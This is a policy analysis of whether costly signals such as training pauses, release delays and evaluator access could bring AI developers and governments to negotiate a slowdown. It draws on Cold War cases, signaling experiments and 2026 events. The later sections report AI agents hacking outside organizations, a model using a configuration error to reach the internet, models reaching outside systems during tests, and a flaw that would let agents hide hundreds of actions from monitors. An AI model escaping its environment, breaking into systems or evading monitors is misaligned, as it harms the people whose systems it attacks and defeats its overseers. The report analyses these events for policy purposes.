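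The biological case resembles AI most closely. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and AI chips have a similar double use, whereas nobody can disguise a tank division or a nuclear explosion as something else. The United States survived the Soviet deception because it still had its nuclear arsenal. A developer that stopped its most advanced work might have no comparable protection if a rival secretly continued.

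AI developers would also have less time. The Soviet test halt lasted about as long as the entire deal in Gan's main example of a monitored AI pause. Bush could spend months on a policy review because the balance of forces in Europe would hardly change in the meantime. A company that waited that long for a competitor's answer might fall a generation of models behind.

The party making the concession also differs. The Soviet Union was declining in 1988, and its neighbors had little reason to expect that it would soon be strong enough to take back what it had given up. A leading AI developer that offers restraint may be about to become much stronger, and Patell and Guest think this kind of power shift makes current behavior a weak guide to future behavior. They also cite research which found that Chinese military analysts regarded Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state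 power. A company's halt might therefore do little to reassure Beijing if the American government continued its own AI programs.

### Osgood's graduated concessions

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood set out a systematic strategy for making such gestures, called "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. One side announces a small concession in advance, explains it as part of a deliberate effort to reduce tension, and invites the other to respond in kind, but does not make the concession depend on a response. It then does exactly what it announced, in a way the other side can check. It keeps making small concessions for a while even without a response, takes larger risks only as the other side reciprocates, and retaliates in proportion if the other side exploits it. Throughout, it keeps enough military strength to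 defend itself.

Supporters of GRIT often cite a speech in June 1963 in which President John F. Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Within two weeks the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence the "Kennedy experiment", but it had no control group, so it can't show whether the speech led to the agreements. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments eight months earlier, and they had already agreed to hold talks on a test ban when Kennedy spoke. The United States had also finished its latest series of atmospheric tests, so it gave up little by making the pledge.

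Laboratory evidence is somewhat better. In a 1978 review, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold reported that players in conflict games tended to cooperate more when an opponent announced a conciliatory move and then carried it out. But these players risked small sums and knew their opponents couldn't destroy them.

Gorbachev's test moratorium followed much of Osgood's advice. He announced it in advance, let outsiders check it and kept extending it even without a response, but the United States still did not join. One reason small steps may fail, Kydd's model suggests, is that an opportunist can copy them. Osgood wanted the opening moves to be safe for the side that made them, so they may reveal little about whether that side can be trusted.

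GRIT also takes time. Two AI companies could exchange a few small gestures, such as delaying a product or sharing a safety test, in the months between major releases, but they might not have time for a long series if each had to wait for the other's reply.

### Do people believe costly signals?

Historical cases leave too many explanations open, so political scientists have turned to experiments. Most of their experiments concern threats, not promises of restraint.

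The result hardest to reconcile with signaling theory comes from three experiments on sunk costs in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016). Quek randomly gave some players more resolve than others. As the theory predicts, the more resolved players were more likely to pay a sunk cost to back up a threat. But contrary to the senders' expectations, recipients were about equally likely to yield whether or not the sender had paid, even though the payoffs were set so that only resolved players should have been willing to pay. Threats that cost nothing deterred 51% of recipients in an online sample and 56% in a laboratory at MIT.

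In a later study, Quek asked 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatens war over territory. Each person read about one of the four kinds of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 was extremely costly. They rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
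| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs, tied hands and installments, a low cost was no more convincing than none. Quek connects this to Fearon's conjecture that a halfhearted signal may suggest the sender isn't resolved enough to send a bigger one. High sunk costs raised the average rating by 0.85 points, and tightly tied hands raised it by 0.46. The 0.35-point increase for high installment costs was too small to distinguish from chance. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both low and high levels.

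These results seem encouraging for anyone who wants to use deposits, but the wording of the threats evidently had a large effect on the ratings. The threats in the first column all cost nothing, which makes them the same threat, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. Reducible costs started from the lowest rating and ended level with tied hands, so part of their advantage may come from an unconvincing description of the costless version.

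The participants also read exactly how much the country had given up, whereas a developer's rivals would have to guess. If people respond weakly even when they know the size of the sacrifice, a short pause in a training run that rivals can't see is unlikely to sway them.

People may also find conciliatory gestures less credible than threatening ones. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that people took the mobilization of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of aggression but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. Gorbachev's cuts had to overcome this kind of skepticism, which may be why they needed to be accompanied by other concessions. However, intelligence analysts who track a rival for years might respond differently from members of the public who read a short description.

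### What a broken promise costs

A promise constrains a state only if breaking it would harm that state. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested one possible harm, the loss of credibility abroad. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future in which either China or Japan announces a massive military buildup. Half also read that the buildup departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All of them then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

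The reminder lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points and the share of people likely to believe it by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell by only 0.16 points, and the share likely to believe it fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Observers therefore seem to punish a rival more than an ally for the same breach. Every participant read about a buildup, so these drops reflect the broken commitment and not the buildup itself.

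But the damage was narrow. Takei found no significant fall in people's willingness to work with either government, and no evidence that China suffered more than Japan on the other measures. Competitors might likewise trust a developer less after it broke a slowdown agreement but still do business with it. The experiment measured what happens after a commitment fails. Takei acknowledges that it did not test whether the prospect of this damage makes people believe the commitment in the first place.

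It is less certain that a leader's own public will punish them for breaking a promise of restraint. Takei reports that in two earlier American experiments, voters disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, but that an attempt to replicate one of the experiments failed.

Even when such punishment exists, it works as a signal only if foreigners expect it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about a country that disputes the presence of a US military base. When its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, the share of participants who expected the leader's own people to approve was 28.6 percentage points lower than when the leader made no threat. The drop was similar for a democracy (27.1 points) and a dictatorship (30.0 points).

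The threat also raised the share of participants who expected an attack by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 points for the dictatorship. These figures compare a threat with no threat, so they don't prove that fear of domestic punishment made the threat believable. Still, Americans did not assume that a dictator could break his word without consequences, which matters for any promise China's government might make about AI. But neither public could punish a broken promise it didn't know about.

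### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is closer to this report's subject. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play companies developing a technology, and analyzed 338 players from 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development and then saw each other's choice. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps, compared with one step for Safe. It also earned 1.4 points more, whatever the other player chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

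The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players shared them if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that people played about as safely when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, although Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90%. The researchers had also measured people's appetite for risk beforehand, but it did not predict their choices.

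The maximum probably mattered so little because the rules let a player gain a lot from a small amount of cheating, at little risk. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback even at the highest maximum. That was worth about 99 points, unless the other player noticed and caught up. Cheating worked best near the end, when the rival had no time to respond.

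The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. By the study's estimates, if a player who had just played Safe and was level in the race had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent played Safe, that chance would be about 65% after the opponent played Unsafe. Each Safe move visibly sacrificed points and speed, so the result offers some hope that rivals respond to restraint by showing restraint themselves. But the experimenters did not assign these moves at random, so the link may not be causal.

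The evidence for the finding in the study's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step behind would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 57%. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of being behind is to lower the chance of choosing Unsafe again.

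### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. They compared 60 players from each of seven models with 340 of the human players. The table gives the average share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds and the weight of the opponent's previous move among the five factors the researchers used to predict each choice.

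| Player | Unsafe moves | Weight of the opponent's previous move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Humans | 56% | 48% |

Three Gemini models chose Unsafe between 73% and 83% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost exactly as often as the average person, but the researchers could predict little about its next move from its opponent's last one. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is also misleading, because that model nearly always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Both copies in a race therefore tended to make the same move, whether or not they were responding to each other.

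Some models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Instructions also had a large effect. In the models tested this way, describing the company's executive as very tolerant of risk, rather than very averse to it, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A simulation of rival labs built on such models could produce almost any amount of restraint, depending on how its designer described the labs.

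The human results are a better guide to how rivals react, but the game left out the secrecy that makes an AI slowdown hard. Players saw every move as soon as both had chosen, so nobody could pretend to be safe. Companies see their competitors' products months after the work behind them. If people mainly respond to a rival's last move, competitors won't hold back in return for a pause they don't know about, and they may keep holding back after a company secretly restarts, until they find out.

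## What have AI companies' costly signals achieved so far?

Since 2023, AI companies have held back products, interrupted training runs and given outsiders access to their offices, usually citing safety. Whether such an act could bring a rival to negotiate depends on the kind and size of the cost the company accepted, whether rivals could see the act, whether the company had another reason for it, and how the rivals responded.

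### Two cases from 2023

CSET examined two early cases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, after months of safety testing. It also published a system card, a long report on the model's dangerous behavior and the safeguards against it. The delay was a sunk cost, and the report gave critics material to use against the company. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and competitors were hurrying to release their own chatbots. CSET suggested that the far more conspicuous ChatGPT launch may have drowned out the signal.

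Anthropic kept its chatbot, Claude, off the market because it did not want to speed up the field. It began offering Claude to users after ChatGPT appeared and released it in March 2023. CSET counted the delay as a signal of restraint and the lost revenue as an installment cost. But Anthropic explained its decision in the middle of a long document on its website, and few people noticed. Rivals could not have held back in return anyway, because the delay was over by the time they could read about it.

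Much the same happened in 2026 with Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models. The technology blog Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If so, the sacrifice was substantial, but he described it four months after the delay had ended.

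### A pledge to pause, and its removal

In September 2023 Anthropic tried to bind itself by promising to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures could not keep up with them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within a year, so the pledge may have set an example. But each company wrote its own rules and could change them.

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. Rivals would most want Anthropic to keep its promise to pause when the race is close. In June Anthropic said it would slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that "never has to be kept".

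Dropping the pause pledge does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Its revenue grew by 45% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In November it raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These figures do not show what Anthropic would have earned if it had kept its word. But if a company can break a promise and still grow this fast, the promise did not bind it very tightly, and rivals can take that into account when it makes another.

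### The July letter

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They warned that AI research might soon become largely automated. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the means to coordinate a slowdown later, not for a slowdown now.

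Most signers probably risked little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it themselves. A count based on LinkedIn figures put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Employees of SpaceX's AI division, whose owner, Elon Musk, had not joined earlier calls to slow down, were notably missing. A signature from one of them might have been stronger evidence of the signer's convictions than hundreds from Anthropic.

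The letter could still help if the companies face an assurance problem, because senior people at each company publicly told the others that they wanted a way to slow down. But the letter could not show what those people would do if stopping meant losing business.

A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It then paused some of its training, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In early September, it announced that only trusted testers would initially get the most powerful hacking abilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. It warned other customers that Astra's safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

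Anthropic was moving in the other direction. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it released new versions of its models that were less likely to refuse or restrict legitimate requests. On medical and biological questions, its safeguards would activate 85% less often. Anthropic was responding to complaints from customers, so this was not necessarily a reaction to OpenAI. But the contrast shows how one company's caution can help a less cautious competitor attract customers.

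### Opening the doors to evaluators

In his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that leading companies give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

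The other replies came just as quickly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, Altman agreed an hour and a half later that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction that evening. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy.

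How much a company risks by admitting evaluators depends on which of its secrets they may see and what they may publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It reported that AI capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's work there began a month before Amodei made his commitment, so he was at least partly promising to continue what Anthropic was already doing.

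In a later post, thezvi welcomed the evaluators' work but wrote that neither company was providing the full access it had promised, because both had intellectual property to protect. OpenAI did let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine its internal systems. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

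These visits show that rivals will accept outside scrutiny if they can limit what becomes public. Evaluators with this access might also be able to confirm that a company had stopped a training run. They would need permission to tell its competitors, though, and a promise to admit evaluators doesn't by itself include that.

### OpenAI's September pause

On September 20 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

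On September 28 OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. The company said it had to balance what the model could do against its unauthorized behavior, KTVU reports. The lost sales are probably a bigger sacrifice than the 11 days, and easier for rivals to see, since they know the model has not gone on sale.

But neither act is much evidence of whether OpenAI would keep a deal, because an opportunist in its position would have had good reason to do the same. A company takes a serious legal and commercial risk by selling a model that may break into other people's computers, or by continuing to train one that may escape. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost". That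 may be true, but an opportunist would probably have paused anyway.

Anthropic kept releasing models after calling for pacing. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's essay and soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes. It released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9. Anthropic had said in a draft of its share prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

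### The delay of November 30

On November 30, Anthropic announced its most detailed set of sacrifices so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he thought the industry had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He presented Anthropic's measures as first steps toward following rules he wanted Congress to impose on every leading developer.

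Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would wait longer if necessary.

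Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but only 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a 12-month lead. Anthropic could lose less of its lead than this if it spent the six weeks improving models it had already pretrained, or used the spare computers to serve customers.

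Under the second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days when a model is much more capable than its predecessor. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor without human guidance.

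A two-week delay could matter at Anthropic because it develops models quickly. Its major releases of September 22 and November 9 were 48 days apart. If it finished training such models at the same interval, the rule would keep each one out of capability research for 29% of the time before the next was ready. Researchers could still use the previous model during the delay, so progress would slow by less than 29%.

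Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A group of 100 would be roughly 2% of the about 5,600 employees the company had on LinkedIn in July, though probably a larger share of those who build models. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

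These measures differ in how much an opportunist would lose by adopting them. Better security is weak evidence of restraint, because a company that meant to race would have just as much reason to stop others from stealing its models. Moving researchers away from capability work is better evidence, although Anthropic can move them back. In principle the 14-day rule is the best signal of the four, because a company that hopes to use its newest model to get ahead of its rivals loses more by leaving it idle than one that would rather see everyone slow down. But an opportunist could announce the rule and ignore it.

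### A real sacrifice, or a delay nobody can check?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the passage about the delay on the forum LessWrong, where readers disagreed about what it meant. One reader, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that the delay was only one of several costly steps. He also thought Anthropic's position was consistent, because a company that believes it would build AI more safely than its rivals has reason to ask everyone to slow down and still refuse to stop alone. Another reader argued that Anthropic wouldn't give up the trust it had earned for such a small gain, at least until superintelligence was only months away. A third expected an employee to expose the company if the delay were a cover for racing.

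A more skeptical reader asked how anyone could know that this was not "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches makes the same objection, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date, nobody will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The blog's author also found no sign that anyone checks the 14-day rule or keeps a public record of which projects use a new model.

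The best evidence that Anthropic changed its plans is the prospectus it filed for investors on October 26. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its defenses against theft. It warned that such pauses could reduce its revenue and leave it behind competitors, Hindustan Times reports, drawing on Reuters. Companies risk lawsuits and penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic changed something.

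The November 30 announcement was also less of a sacrifice because the prospectus had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier to any rival who read it. Anthropic had described the delay to investors as a business risk before the share sale, and Amodei presented it as proof of responsibility 11 days after trading began. The filing gave protection against theft as the reason, and the essay added alignment. Both reasons could be genuine, but rivals have only Anthropic's word for how much each one mattered.

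Skeptics can also point to what Anthropic was asking for in private. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and it would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. By the end of November, Amodei wanted an agency with the power to block models and said states should be free to go further in most areas. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have been asking for more in public than it would settle for.

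Anthropic's share price does not show how costly the delay was. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, closing at $106.45, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. But investors had known of the delay since October, so the price may already have reflected it.

Other things were also pushing the shares up. The index company MSCI was about to add Anthropic to its global indexes, which forces funds that track them to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day. The German market report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) names the essay as the trigger but says nobody can prove it, and notes that several cybersecurity companies rose 8% to 12% the same day.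 By December 3, a six-day rally had taken the shares to a record $122.18, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic is reliable. It believes a reliable company would announce such a delay 80% of the time. An opportunist might do so 60% of the time, because it had a gap in its schedule or wanted to influence a law. The announcement should then raise the rival's confidence from 50% to 57%. If independent evaluators had confirmed the original date and what the company did in the meantime, an opportunist might have gone through with the delay only 10% of the time. The rival's confidence should then rise to 89%, even though Anthropic would have given up the same six weeks in both cases.

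### OpenAI's statement the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published a statement, "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed that the industry limit how far AI can surpass human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called on other leading developers to make the same commitment.

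They suggested setting the thresholds with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI considers it the closest available approximation to a model's IQ. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still follow what a model is doing (monitorability).

The statement included one commitment that could put OpenAI at a disadvantage. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its models' perplexity over time, even though rivals could use the figures to judge how fast it is advancing. But outsiders can't verify the figures, because OpenAI calculates them with private code. Pachocki, who had proposed the measure on November 22, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from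 techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

Altman and Brockman left out most of what a deal would need. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. They also gave governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wanted a law. Both companies wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing certain thresholds, and Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step toward a common scale. The two rivals have therefore begun to discuss how to measure progress, which is one of the terms they would have to negotiate.

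OpenAI's statement was probably not a response to Anthropic's delay. It followed too soon, and it built on an essay Pachocki had published eight days earlier. Altman and Brockman argued for common standards by pointing to their own September pause. They said they were making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies followed comparable standards. Anthropic's announcement couldn't remove that uncertainty, because OpenAI could not check the delay either.

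### Words, matched acts and negotiated terms

| Act | Main cost to the company | Could rivals check it? | Another reason for it | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude held back, 2022–23 | Lost sales | Only after it ended | More time for testing | None; they hurried |
| GPT-4 system card, 2023 | Months of delay | They could read the card | A safer product | Similar reports later |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | Damage to its reputation if broken | They could read the text | Discouraging regulation | Similar frameworks |
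| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Exposure of secrets | Partly | Goodwill in Washington | A matching promise from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause | Lost training time | Only from published accounts | Stopping further escapes | No matching pause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Lost sales | Yes | Avoiding lawsuits | No matching delay |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Part of its lead | No | Preventing theft | No matching delay |
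| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Slower research | No | Supporting a proposed law | No matching rule |

Most responses to Amodei's first essay were only statements. Musk and Hassabis endorsed it without committing their companies to anything comparable. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is the clearest case of a company agreeing to match a competitor's costly signal. That signal was also among the easiest to match, since OpenAI did not have to delay a product or stop a training run.

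The closest thing to negotiated terms is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed in late September. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On December 3 the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and set some deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By the end of December 2026, each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor its models' safety, and would announce how it planned to keep those models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to minimum standards for these controls by January 31, 2027, and would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

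These terms apply to all six companies, and outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline. The companies have accepted supervision of how they develop AI, but none of the deadlines requires them to train models more slowly. They also negotiated the terms with the White House present, whereas a direct deal between competitors to slow down could run into antitrust law.

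Anthropic's unilateral offer may have influenced the accord. Amodei writes that the accord called for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and the companies signed it less than three weeks after his first essay. If that essay helped shape the terms, it is the strongest example so far of a costly signal leading to a negotiated agreement. But by then the administration had its own reasons to want outside auditors.

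### Signals, accidents and elections

The companies made these promises during a run of embarrassing disclosures. KTVU lists the main ones: OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, Anthropic admitted on July 30 that its models had hacked three organizations, Meta reported a similar breach on August 5, and Google acknowledged on September 18 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. All four therefore had reason to become more cautious, regardless of what their competitors did.

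They were also under political pressure. The September essay came less than eight weeks before the midterm elections and shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning about the danger to humanity. Members of Congress were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. The leaders of four rival companies could therefore take the same position within nine hours because they faced the same threat, without having learned to trust each other.

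Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses almost completely. They also explain why companies were looking for some safety measure to announce in September, but not why OpenAI chose the one Anthropic had proposed a few hours earlier. Anthropic's example probably had more influence on which measure OpenAI adopted than on whether it adopted one.

The six-week delay should be a better test of what a signal can do on its own, because Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused it. It isn't a perfect test, because other pressures were present too. In the prospectus that first disclosed the delay, Anthropic also reported that four of its models had reached outside computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Control of Congress was about to change, and calls for new restrictions were growing. Even with these pressures, no competitor publicly offered in the days after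 the essay to postpone a training run in return.

Three days is too short to expect a serious answer, and rivals may be waiting to see what Anthropic does in January. They have little to gain by replying with a delay of their own, because Anthropic had already decided to wait and they could benefit from those six weeks without offering anything.

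## Can one government's signal or threat bring another to agree?

Anthropic lost part of its lead by delaying, but a company can't promise that its government will hold back. If a slowdown has to include China, the American and Chinese governments must negotiate it themselves. A government can try to get a rival to negotiate by giving something up first to reassure it, or by threatening it with consequences it won't accept. American researchers have developed a detailed proposal for each approach.

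### Pause first, then negotiate

The day after Anthropic announced its delay, Lifland (2026) made the case for reassurance on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. It said American negotiators should then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown, and that development should resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race to superintelligence whatever happened. Under this fallback, which the group calls Plan B, the United States should still go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

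The proposal depends on how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Lifland expects this to take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks China probably has to take part. Amodei (2026) was more hopeful, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But he thinks the American lead over China is rarely longer than a year, so even a delay that short would probably require either Chinese cooperation or a longer lead. Anthropic has argued for a longer lead. It says that stricter export controls and measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their answers might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

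Measures by a single company gain very little time by comparison. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Even the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

### What Plan A asks of both countries

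The AI Futures Project would most like to negotiate Plan A, a deal it set out in July 2026 in a detailed scenario, *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the scenario, the two governments begin by declaring their computing facilities and pausing new training runs. They also take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, reports that the scenario's authors expect the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.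 Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips, roughly 5% of the current total, are untraced, which suggests that a secret project could have more chips than the scenario assumes.

Training then resumes under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together. Companies must publish how they train their models, but not the models' weights, so that rivals can spot dangerous practices and catch up with the leader. In the mid-2030s development pauses again, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Researchers use those systems to work on alignment, and the pause can last until they solve it.

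The scenario also includes a plan to make a breakout less rewarding. Because both countries would keep building data centers during the deal, its collapse could start a faster race than the one the deal had stopped. As a remedy, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would put its new data centers in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its machines to prevent their capture. This is a reducible cost, since a country keeps the use of its chips only as long as the deal survives. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, accepts that building so many data centers is wise only if verification and the arrangements for destroying them are both reliable.

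Alexander thinks China might agree because it is behind and would prefer a compulsory tie to losing, and because it has its own worries about disruption and loss of control. The first reason applies equally to an opportunist, which would welcome a deal that held the leader back while it caught up. China's acceptance would be weak evidence that it would comply, so the deal would have to rely on inspection.

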